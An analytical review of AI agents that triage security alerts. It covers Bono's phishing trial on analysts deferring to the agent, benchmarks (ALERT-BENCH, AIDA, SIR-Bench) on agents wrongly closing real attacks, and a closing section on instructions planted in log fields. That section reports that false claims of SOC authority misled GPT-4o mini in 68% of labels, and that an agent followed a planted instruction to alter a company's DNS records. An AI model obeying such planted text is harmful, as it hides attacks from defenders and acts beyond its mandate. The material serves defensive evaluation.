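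Every queue had four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, plus one wrongly cleared and one wrongly flagged email.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Sees the agent's verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | random | no |
| Blind | 59 | the five flagged emails first | no |
| Aware | 56 | the five flagged emails first | yes |

Comparing Blind with Control isolates the effect of the order. Comparing Aware with Blind isolates the effect of the verdicts, the explanations and the knowledge that an AI was involved. Comparing Aware with Control measures the combined effect of all of these. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious ones were correct, which was true of their queues.

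Analysts who finished in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. Analysts got four points for each malicious email they correctly identified and one point for each harmless one.

### Why the productivity gain is so large

In normal use, the product resolves emails it judges non-malicious, so analysts review only the rest. Bono calls this the resolve-benign protocol. Everyone in the trial read all 25 emails, so the headline results are his estimates of how the protocol would perform. He combined the analysts' answers on the five flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the other 20.

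Under this protocol, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group, assuming that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious and the agent makes no mistakes. The gain is smaller under less favourable assumptions, but Bono reports all of these gains as statistically significant at the 99% level. The third column below is calculated from the first two.

| Malicious share of reported emails | Agent's precision | Increase in the malicious share of what analysts read | Gain in malicious emails found per minute |
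|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 8.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 6.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 5 times | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 4 times | 3.1 times |

Bono applied the same protocol to the Blind group's answers and attributed 83% of the headline gain to removing harmless emails from the queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

The measure does not count the attacks that the agent closes, because its formula leaves out the agent's recall. For the Aware group, Bono multiplied the agent's precision by the share of its correct malicious verdicts that analysts confirmed, then divided by the average review time. An agent that closed half of all malicious emails would get the same score as one that closed none, as long as the two flagged similar emails.

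Microsoft advertises "550% faster malicious email detection", which is equivalent to the trial's 6.5-fold gain. But the Aware group spent 53% longer than the Control group on each malicious email (p = 0.006). They spent somewhat less time on harmless emails, and their 11% time saving over the whole queue could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

### Accuracy when the agent closes emails

Bono's headline accuracy gain of 77% is in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives the results under the resolve-benign protocol.

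| | Control | Aware, agent always right | Aware, agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The gain in precision is partly automatic, because analysts cannot raise a false alarm about an email they never see. For the same reason, the combined recall of agent and analysts cannot exceed the agent's own. Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged, so if the agent flags 80% of all malicious emails, combined recall is 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70%. The agent would need a recall of about 90% for combined recall to match the Control group's 79%.

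After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates that the imperfect agent reduced recall by 4 percentage points instead of 9. The published figures don't fully explain this adjustment. The least experienced analysts had recall 8 to 9 points higher, but their share of the two groups differed by only 11 points, which would account for about one point of the change.

Bono's conclusion that the productivity gains did not reduce protection is too strong. He found no statistically significant loss of recall (p = 0.497), but that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. One of his research questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of the manual level, and the interval is too wide to answer it. The improvement with a perfect agent is also uncertain, with an interval from just above zero to about 26 points.

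### When the agent was wrong

The trial also shows how often analysts called an email malicious with and without the agent's verdict.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control: called it malicious | Aware: called it malicious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | malicious | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| Malicious | not malicious | 83% | 54% | 0.001 |
| Harmless | not malicious | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
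| Harmless | malicious | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |

Analysts who saw a malicious email wrongly labelled as non-malicious missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. Each analyst had only one such email, so this is roughly 26 misses among 56 people against 9 among 52. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is greater because the analysts all reviewed the same ten emails.

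The order of the queue may explain some of the difference. Aware analysts reached the wrongly cleared email after the five flagged ones, in a long run of mostly harmless messages, whereas Control analysts could see it at any point in the queue. A comparison with the Blind group would separate the effects of verdict and order, but Bono's table of responses to agent errors covers only Aware and Control.

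Bono also concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, because the Aware group accepted false ones only slightly more often than the Control group made the same mistake. But the interval for this difference runs from about 13 percentage points less often to 25 points more often, so the trial could have missed a substantial tendency to defer to the agent.

### Is it worth reading what the agent has cleared?

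Bono argues that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent judged non-malicious, since they usually agreed with those verdicts. But analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, even after seeing its verdict. The following estimates for one queue combine the accuracy and timing results. The paper labels the times as seconds, but the per-email and whole-queue figures are consistent only if the times are in minutes.

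| Workflow | Attacks found, of 5 | False alarms, of 20 harmless emails | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57 minutes |
| Analysts see the verdicts and read everything | 4.1 | 3.2 | 50 minutes |
| Agent closes what it judges non-malicious | 3.5 | 0.5 | about 15 minutes |

When analysts read every email with the agent's help, they found as many attacks as without it, with fewer than half the false alarms. If they close the emails the agent cleared instead of reading them, they save about 35 minutes per queue but miss about one attack in every two queues. Reading those emails would therefore take a little over an hour for each additional attack found.

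Whether that hour is well spent depends on what else the analysts could do with it. In a SOC with a backlog of flagged emails, analysts should read those first, because they would find 3.5 attacks in 15 minutes. After that, reading the cleared emails is worthwhile if missing a phishing attack would be worse than spending an hour and dealing with the resulting false alarms.

A SOC that checks only a sample of closures should consider hiding the agent's verdict from the reviewers. The Aware group recognised only 54% of the attacks the agent had missed, compared with 83% for the control group. If reviewers performed like the Aware group, the SOC would underestimate the agent's miss rate by nearly half.

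### Automation bias, or a reasonable bet

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warn that growing automation increases this risk for SOC analysts.

Some of the deference in Bono's trial was sensible, given what he told analysts and how he scored them. Analysts earned four points for correctly classifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so calling an email malicious scored better on average if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. They knew that only 5% of the agent's non-malicious verdicts were wrong. To justify overruling one, they needed evidence about five times as likely in a malicious email as in a harmless one. The bonus for speed also discouraged long checks. The trial therefore cannot show how much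 of the increase in misses came from bias and how much from reasonable decisions that turned out to be wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Elastic's button for closing a case as "AI Correct" similarly makes agreement the easier option.

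*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a university SOC, identified seven tickets on which the assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts. In all seven, the assistant drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had mistaken a malware sample cited in the alert's documentation for something found on the machine.

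This fits the trial's broader pattern, in which analysts were more willing to question the assistant's malicious verdicts than its benign ones. However, the benign verdicts may simply have been right. Some disagreements may also have been about what counts as benign, because analysts closed tickets as benign when the network had already dropped the suspicious traffic.

### Two simulations without analysts

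Two later papers use simulations to study how SOCs should combine human and machine judgement. Neither measured real analysts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, studied how a system should display its confidence. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm and that a correct escalation has no downside, which puts the threshold for escalating at a 1/11 probability of an attack, or about 9%.

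The researchers trained two standard classifiers on a public set of network traffic and modeled each display as a fixed rule for how the analyst responds. One display showed calibrated confidence scores, adjusted so that, for example, about 30% of alerts scored at 30% should be attacks.

| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Missed attacks: logistic regression | Missed attacks: random forest |
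|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% | 23,693 | 27,400 |
| Raw confidence | 70% | 32,490 | 27,509 |
| Calibrated confidence with a cost-based recommendation | 9% | 2,286 | 77 |

The last display also produced the most false alarms, about 20,400 and 18,000, but had by far the lowest total cost. This result mainly reflects the choice of thresholds. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that people who see raw confidence escalate only above 70% and that people who see the recommendation always follow it. They changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the comparison does not show how much calibration helped. An extra rule to escalate uncertain alerts, with probabilities between 45% and 55%, had no effect because those alerts were already far above the 9% threshold.

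Analysts in Bono's trial received accurate information about the agent's reliability and still missed 46% of the attacks it wrongly cleared. A cleared email would have a 5% chance of being malicious, which is also below the 9% threshold. Without other evidence, an analyst following the cost-based rule would close it unless a missed attack cost more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a 40-person study to test the displays but have not run it.

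Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated imperfect human review. Three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts who review a flagged event confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. The system acts automatically on every flagged event that nobody reviews. If analysts review a random share *r* of them, the probability of detecting and acting on an attack is

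0.984 × (0.9*r* + 1 − *r*).

Raising *r* from 12% to 100% lowers this probability from 0.971 to 0.885 and the false-alarm rate from 0.126 to 0.007. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing everything is not best for detection.

The probability falls because the calculation assumes the system acts on all unreviewed alerts, so human review can cancel correct actions but not add any. If the SOC instead closes unreviewed alerts, the probability becomes 0.984 × 0.9*r*, which rises from about 0.11 to 0.89 over the same range. The default for unreviewed alerts matters far more here than the analysts' 10% error rate.

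Detection alone is also a poor basis for choosing how much to review. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks. Among 10,000 events, full review would miss about 17 more attacks than no review, but it would prevent nearly 1,200 automatic actions against harmless activity, such as disconnecting an employee's computer. Leaving aside the cost of analysts' time, full review would be better unless a missed attack cost more than about 68 times as much as a wrongful action. The paper recommends reviewing only some events, but when each error and each review has a fixed cost, the best choice under its formulas is always either no review or full review.

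The assumed accuracy of the analysts may be optimistic too. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts confirmed 88% of real attacks, close to the 90% assumed in the simulation, but they also accepted 54% of false alarms, compared with the simulation's 5%. With the trial's figures, full review would reduce the false-alarm rate only to about 0.077. This is only a rough check, because judging emails is a different task and the 54% comes from five emails.

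### What the trial leaves untested

Bono placed one error of each type at random in every queue, but an attacker would try to cause many errors of the same type. Suppose the agent clears 20 emails, one of them malicious, and an attacker then finds a wording that gets five more malicious emails through. The share of non-malicious verdicts that are correct drops from 95% to 76%, but analysts who still believed the 95% figure would trust the agent as much as before. Under the resolve-benign protocol, they would not see any of the six malicious emails. Attackers might also plant text in an email to make the agent's explanation misleading, whereas Bono's false explanations were generic and taken from harmless emails.

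An attacker could also benefit from wrong malicious verdicts, because the agent puts flagged emails first. Correct malicious verdicts could help too, if the attacker sent hundreds of crude phishing emails as decoys. Each decoy would count as a true positive, so the number of attacks found per minute could rise during the flood.

The trial measured a single session of about an hour with an unfamiliar tool. Analysts might trust the agent more after months of correct verdicts, or less after seeing it fail. The analysts in the trial also worked from prepared files and could not ask the employee who reported an email whether it was expected.

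It is also unclear how far the results apply to alerts other than phishing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) reports that analysts using Dropzone AI completed simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy, which suggests the benefits extend beyond phishing. But an email usually contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, while an alert about a stolen account may require searching several logs, which makes it harder for an analyst to notice that the AI's verdict is wrong.

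## ALERT-BENCH: how often language-model agents dismiss real attacks

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, which tests language-model agents on alerts that they must investigate by searching logs. Agents using five standard methods closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts about real attacks. The agents made these mistakes themselves, whereas Bono planted the wrong verdicts in his trial. The researchers then built a system called AIDA that closed only 3.1% of the alerts about real attacks. However, escalating every alert from two detection rules and closing the rest would have done slightly better on the same alerts.

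### One alert and four days of logs

The logs come from a simulated company network at the Austrian Institute of Technology, which ran eight versions of a multi-stage attack. Tsegai and colleagues chose the version with the fewest alerts, 45,544 according to the *AIT Alert Data Set*. Its logs cover four days of mostly ordinary activity, during which an attacker searched a web server for hidden directories, scanned its WordPress software for vulnerabilities, probed other services and gained higher privileges on a machine.

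The researchers replayed these logs in order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts as it would have at the time. They sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 relate to the attack. Simulated employees and routine system activity caused the other 1,022.

The agent starts with only one alert. It can look up alerts by rule, machine and time, search for a user or an internet address, count alerts, and look for spikes or unusual combinations. It chooses which searches to run and when to stop, then escalates or closes the alert. The correct answer stays hidden until scoring.

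### Five ways to run an investigation

All five methods used the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the same search tools. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's rates and totals.

| Method | How it reaches a decision | Searches allowed | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | False-negative rate | Benign alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | searches briefly, then decides | 3 | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
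| ReAct | uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attack alerts and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. CoVe used more than 33,000 tokens per alert and had the worst results.

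The methods often missed different attack alerts. All five closed the same 26, but at least one method escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also send 143 benign ones to analysts.

These rates are per alert, and all 225 attack alerts belong to a single campaign. Even CoVe escalated 67 of them, so none of the methods would have missed the campaign entirely. An analyst who recognised any one of those alerts could have uncovered the rest. The rates would matter more for an attack that raised only two or three alerts.

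### Treating an empty search as evidence of safety

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found one. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt.

An empty search supports closing an alert only if a real attack would probably have left something for that search to find. In this benchmark, empty searches were usually uninformative. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) came from the attack. Attack alerts make up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing alerts at random would have been about as accurate. When agents closed an alert after finding at least one record, they were wrong only about 9% of the time.

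More searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Each empty result seems to have made the alert look safer, even though the second search may have been no better chosen than the first.

The researchers did not vary the search results while keeping the alert the same, so the figures show only an association. Alerts with few related records might also be harder to judge for other reasons. Still, a comparison of two methods suggests that retrieval was a large part of the problem. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records.

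### Reviews that made decisions worse

Self-Refine and CoVe both make a decision and then review it within the same conversation, where the model can still see its earlier reasoning.

| | Self-Refine | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions made wrong | 79 | 132 |
| F1 score before and after review | 0.665, then 0.550 | 0.669, then 0.371 |

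Self-Refine's review escalated about six fewer attack alerts than before, even though it mostly turned closures into escalations. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's review lost 54 correctly escalated attack alerts and added about as many false alarms.

Self-Refine found no new records in 74 of its 95 reversals, so it was usually reinterpreting the same evidence. 3CX made a similar mistake when it repeated its VirusTotal check on the same file. A second look is more useful if it brings in new evidence or somebody who does not know the first answer.

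### Closing alerts on thinner evidence

An agent should investigate at least as thoroughly before closing an alert as before escalating one, because a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again. None of the five methods required this, and the number of searches before closing and before escalating differed by no more than 25%.

Four of the methods made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. CoVe averaged 1.68 before closing and 2.55 before escalating, and ReAct averaged 0.92 and 1.24. Direct-Prompt showed no difference. Some of the gap may come from the alerts themselves, since a web scan leaves many similar records and a routine login may leave few.

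### How AIDA divides the work

AIDA splits the investigation between four roles. Three of them are separate language-model agents, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software.

1. The **Strategist** reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round. It then commits to a proposed decision and cites the evidence for it.
2. The **Executor** runs the searches and records the results. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
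3. The **Adversary** checks the proposal against the evidence, without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that something important is missing.
4. The **Judge** weighs the proposal and the objection, then either decides or asks for another round. It must decide by the third round.

The roles share an Investigation Ledger, which holds the alert, every search result, each proposal and objection, and the final decision. Agents can add entries but cannot change earlier ones, so an analyst can later see what information the system had when it made the decision.

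The Judge has a stricter standard for closing an alert. It should have either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closure. A search that finds nothing is not enough on its own. To escalate, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. If neither standard is met in the last round, the Judge still has to choose between closing and escalating, and AIDA has no rule that sends such alerts to a person by default.

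In one example, the Strategist saw seven successful email logins to one account within three minutes and proposed escalation with 95% confidence. The Adversary replied that an email program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and closed the alert, noting no failed logins or links to an attack. Closing it was correct, but an intruder using a password stolen from an employee's computer could produce the same records. All 433 alerts about successful email logins in the sample are benign, so it does not test whether AIDA would catch that intruder.

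### Where the improvement came from

AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 benign ones. Its investigation load was 18.4%, higher than for any of the five methods. Most of that was unavoidable, because escalating only the attack alerts would have meant a load of 18.0%. In a SOC where attacks are rarer, the load would be lower and a larger share of the escalations would be false alarms. If AIDA made errors at the same rate on NCSA's roughly 13,764 alerts a day, it would escalate about 160 benign ones each day.

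The improvement in recall came entirely from the Strategist. The Judge overruled it on 31 alerts, all benign ones that the Strategist had proposed escalating, which cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The later review caught none of the attacks the Strategist had missed, so the false-negative rate was 3.1% before and after it. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never requested a second round.

Tsegai and colleagues tested how much each role contributes by removing the Adversary, the Judge or both. They used 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The counts are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

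| Roles used, besides the Executor | Attack alerts closed | Benign alerts escalated | F1 | Full system's F1 advantage (95% interval) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 0.035 (−0.004 to 0.093) | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 0.057 (0.008 to 0.131) | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 0.006 (−0.020 to 0.061) | 15,383 |
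| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | | 36,988 |

Only the interval for removing the Judge excludes zero. The version without the Adversary used less than half as many tokens as the full system and closed two fewer attack alerts, but it escalated three more benign ones. These differences are too small to show which version is better. But if a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, as stated in AIDA's instructions to its agents, the version without the Adversary is at least as attractive as the full system.

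Even the Strategist alone did much better than Direct-Prompt, whose F1 score on the full sample was 0.744. One likely reason is the Strategist's instructions, in which the researchers wrote that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm and that for scans "the alert payload itself" is often the only signal. All but five of the attack alerts in the sample came from web scanning. The researchers had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the instructions may be fitted to this kind of attack. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much they contributed, but the researchers do not report such a test.

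The full system takes 12.7 seconds and costs about $0.109 per alert, compared with $0.016 to $0.107 for the five methods. At NCSA's alert volume, it would cost about $1,500 a day. If cost is proportional to tokens, the Adversary and Judge account for about $0.09 per alert, or roughly $3.50 for each false alarm they prevented, which is worthwhile if preventing one saves an analyst even ten minutes.

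The choice of model also matters. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952 on the 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, caught only 9% of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all of them but escalated 31 benign alerts.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts, half of which were attacks. That test gives the model the relevant network recording with each alert, so it does not show whether GPT-5 would draw the wrong conclusion when a search returns nothing.

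### Two rules would have done as well

Tsegai and colleagues list the sample's alerts by detection rule. Wazuh's rule for 400-range web server errors, which covers requests for pages that do not exist, produced 187 alerts. Its rule for repeated errors from the same source produced 33, and all 220 alerts came from the attack.

A policy that escalated those two rules and closed everything else would have had these results:

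| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA | Two web-server rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed, of 225 | 91 | 7 | 5 |
| Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.596 | 0.969 | 0.978 |
| F1 | 0.744 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| Investigation load | 10.8% | 18.4% | 17.6% |

This calculation picks the rules after looking at the answers. The researchers note that the attack alerts are concentrated in two web-server rules but do not test a policy based on those rules. They excluded classifiers that need labelled examples because they were studying agents without such training. Still, anyone looking at the labels on the 170 development alerts would probably have noticed the same pattern.

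The two rules would miss five attack alerts that came from other rules, three for service scanning and two for gaining higher privileges. AIDA caught one of the alerts about higher privileges and closed the other four. That alert may be more useful to an analyst than another hundred about web scanning, and the F1 score doesn't reflect this. But one catch out of five is weak evidence that AIDA can find attacks a simple rule would miss.

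A SOC could have got similar results without seeing the correct labels. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, studied the same four days. Ranking the Wazuh alerts by each rule's preset severity level gave an almost perfect AUC of 0.99, though the SOC would still have to choose a cut-off.

Severity is much less reliable elsewhere. Its average AUC across eight sets of alerts was 0.72, compared with 0.92 for a score that also counted how many alerts, and how many different kinds, had occurred close together. In one set, analysts who read the top 10% of alerts would find about 8 of 51 attack alerts if they sorted by severity and 50 if they used the combined score. A desktop computer can score 413 alerts a second this way, and Uetz and colleagues argue that language-model systems should have to beat this score to justify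 their cost. In *CT0*, a trained model lost to sorting by alert count. Those weak results came from six of the eight scenarios in the same family of data and, judging by the alert counts, this scenario was one of the six.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second scenario with a wider range of attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two benign ones. This is encouraging, but AIDA could still miss up to 25% of similar attack alerts. They give no results on this scenario for the five earlier methods or for a simple rule.

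The one miss was another retrieval failure. The attacker had tried many web addresses, but the Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert. That address appeared only once, so the search returned the original alert and none of the surrounding scan. The Adversary and Judge agreed with closing the alert because they had the same incomplete evidence and could not run their own searches.

### SIR-Bench: finding evidence beyond the alert

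An agent could do well on most of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts by restating what the alert says. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this alert parroting and try to measure it in *SIR-Bench*. They work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and tested their own agent.

SIR-Bench has 794 cases, 475 of which are attacks. The researchers created the cases by replaying 129 patterns from past incidents, with variations, in test cloud accounts. Security engineers listed what a thorough investigation of each case should find, and marked the findings that require a search because they are not in the alert.

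The benchmark gives separate scores for the triage decision, the findings that require a search, and the use of the expected tools. The agent used all the expected tools every time, so the third score adds little information. A finding counts if its wording overlaps enough with the engineers' version. This test agreed with human judgement 91.3% of the time, but it is crude, because "the user opened the file" and "the user never opened the file" share most of their words.

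The agent detected 97.1% of attacks but reported only 41.9% of the findings that required a search. It can evidently make the right decision without uncovering most of the evidence. An analyst who takes over the case might therefore have to repeat much of the investigation.

Begimher and colleagues report that the agent correctly rejected 73.4% of benign cases, but their results for individual attack categories add up to about 69%. Their figures for depth of investigation are also inconsistent. They report that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases overall, but no category exceeds 61.2%.

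SIR-Bench compares the agent with experienced analysts, who reportedly detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of benign cases. The paper attributes these figures to "SOC operational data" without giving a sample size or further source, and the analysts did not work on the SIR-Bench cases. The comparison therefore does not show that the agent is better than people. At the recalculated rate of 69%, the agent would also fall just below the human range for benign cases.

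The combined score has a further error. It is meant to weight detecting attacks much more heavily than rejecting benign cases. The paper reports 0.942 for the agent and about 0.86 for analysts, but the printed formula reverses the weights and gives about 0.75 and 0.76, which would put the analysts slightly ahead. Swapping two terms in the formula reproduces the reported scores almost exactly, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the calculation.

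The false alarms would be a serious problem at a realistic attack rate. On the earlier example day, with 9,980 benign alerts and time for 520 reviews, an agent that rejected 73.4% of benign alerts would escalate more than 2,600 of them. SIR-Bench's benign cases were designed to look suspicious, so the agent would probably do better on ordinary alerts, but it would need to cut its false alarms by about 80% to fit within the analysts' time.

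### Attackers who were not trying to mislead the agent

The recorded attackers in ALERT-BENCH did not try to influence the triage agent. The Austrian researchers simulated them in 2022, years before AIDA existed. According to the *AIT Log Data Set V2.0*, the settings and order of the attacks varied between versions. However, the recorded attacks cannot change in response to which alerts an agent closes or escalates.

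The closest thing to deception was aimed at anomaly detectors rather than language-model agents. *DeepChronos* (2026) explains that the creators of the data started stealing files near the beginning of the simulation. That timing was a challenge for anomaly detectors because they often learn what is normal from the first few days, assuming that no attack is under way.

The false-negative rates therefore come from agents misjudging evidence that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who knew about the empty-search failure could make each request look unrelated to the others, so that a narrow search found nothing. Flooding would also be easy, because anyone can trigger hundreds of web-server errors by requesting pages that don't exist. AIDA and the two-rule policy would probably escalate most of these errors, and the benchmark would count each escalation as correct, but analysts at a constantly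 scanned network like NCSA's would gain little from reading them.

AIDA's instructions allow its Judge to close an alert if the alert's content shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour, but in a web request the attacker writes much of that content, including the requested address and the name of the program making the request. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may make mistakes when attackers influence the evidence, and they recommend human review of important decisions. Begimher and colleagues plan to test their agent against planted instructions.

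## Instructions hidden in log data

An attacker can often write directly to a triage agent, because the agent reads logs and logs record what outsiders send. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether such text could mislead a language model. The unprotected model labelled 68% of malicious log entries benign when the text falsely claimed to come from someone in authority at the SOC.

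### Why logs contain attackers' text

Anyone sending a web request can put almost any text in the requested address and in the user agent, which names the requesting program, and web servers usually log both. Usernames in failed logins and the names in DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses, can also contain almost any text and are usually logged. An attacker needs no account or access to the network, because failed attempts are recorded too.

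Analysts need to see exactly what an attacker sent, so logs should record it faithfully. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that faithful recording also carries the attacker's text to every system that later reads the log. That text can be several pages long. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, found that outsiders could insert nearly 15 kilobytes of text into the logs of the AI assistant OpenClaw.

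Text from a blocked attack can still reach an AI agent through the logs. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in which a firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded it in full. An AI agent that later read the log followed the instruction planted in the request in nine of ten attempts. The agent had access to the company's DNS records and changed them to redirect web and email traffic.

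Instructions hidden in log data are harmless to software that only stores and searches logs. A language model, however, receives the SOC's instructions and the log entries as one stretch of text. Developers can mark where the log begins and tell the model to treat it as evidence, but neither measure guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the log.

Deleting every field that outsiders can write to would delete much of the evidence. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker puts database commands into a web request, so the same field can contain both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

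### The experiment

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text. A direct override imitates a command from the system's operator to ignore earlier instructions. A persona hijack imitates a colleague with authority who has already approved the activity. Context manipulation imitates the log's structure or an earlier verdict, so that the model treats the matter as settled. An obfuscated payload looks like encoded data.

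The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It performed three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarising the incident and recommending a response. Combining four kinds of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions. Each used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. The researchers added the text to one randomly chosen field in each malicious entry and left the benign entries unchanged.

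An attack on labels succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. A summary counted as misled if it followed the planted instruction, omitted the attack or wrongly concluded that the activity was benign. A recommendation counted as misled if it proposed no action or discouraged escalation.

The first of the four levels had no defences. The second marked the start and end of each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The other two kept this marking. One added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases, and the other restricted the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Nobody tested the filter and the restricted output together.

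| Task | What the text imitates | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | log structure or verdict | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | log structure or verdict | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
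| Recommendation | command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | log structure or verdict | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Most of these rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points.

### False authority worked where commands failed

Direct commands never got a malicious entry labelled benign, even without defences. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that safety training targets this well-known kind of attack. A false claim of authority is harder to reject because it resembles information a triage system should use. SOCs approve some unusual activity, and a note of approval would be good evidence if it came from the SOC's own records.

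Text that imitated encoded data failed in all 12 of its conditions, so it served as an accidental control. GPT-4o mini evidently recognised the attacks when the added text had no effect, so its failures in the table came from the planted text rather than an inability to spot attacks. This also means the synthetic attacks were easy to recognise. Planted text might work better on a real alert that is already ambiguous.

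In the earlier example of one day's triage, the system escalated 19 of 20 attack alerts and 499 benign ones. If every attack alert carried a false claim of authority that worked 68% of the time, only about six would reach analysts. Analysts would then investigate about 505 alerts instead of 518, and probably nobody would notice the difference.

### How much the defences helped

Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average success rate was 26.6% without defences, 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages include kinds of text that rarely or never worked. An attacker who used the most effective text for each task would have succeeded 68% of the time without defences, 43% with marked fields, 26% with the filter and 30% with restricted output. The filter did slightly better than restricted output against this attacker, although the difference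 could be due to chance.

Marked fields alone were the best defence for labelling, the task closest to deciding whether to escalate or close an alert. The most effective injected text succeeded 17% of the time against marked fields, 22% against the filter and 33% against restricted output. Restricted output had the best overall average, so a SOC that chose its defence by that average would have picked the worst of the three for triage.

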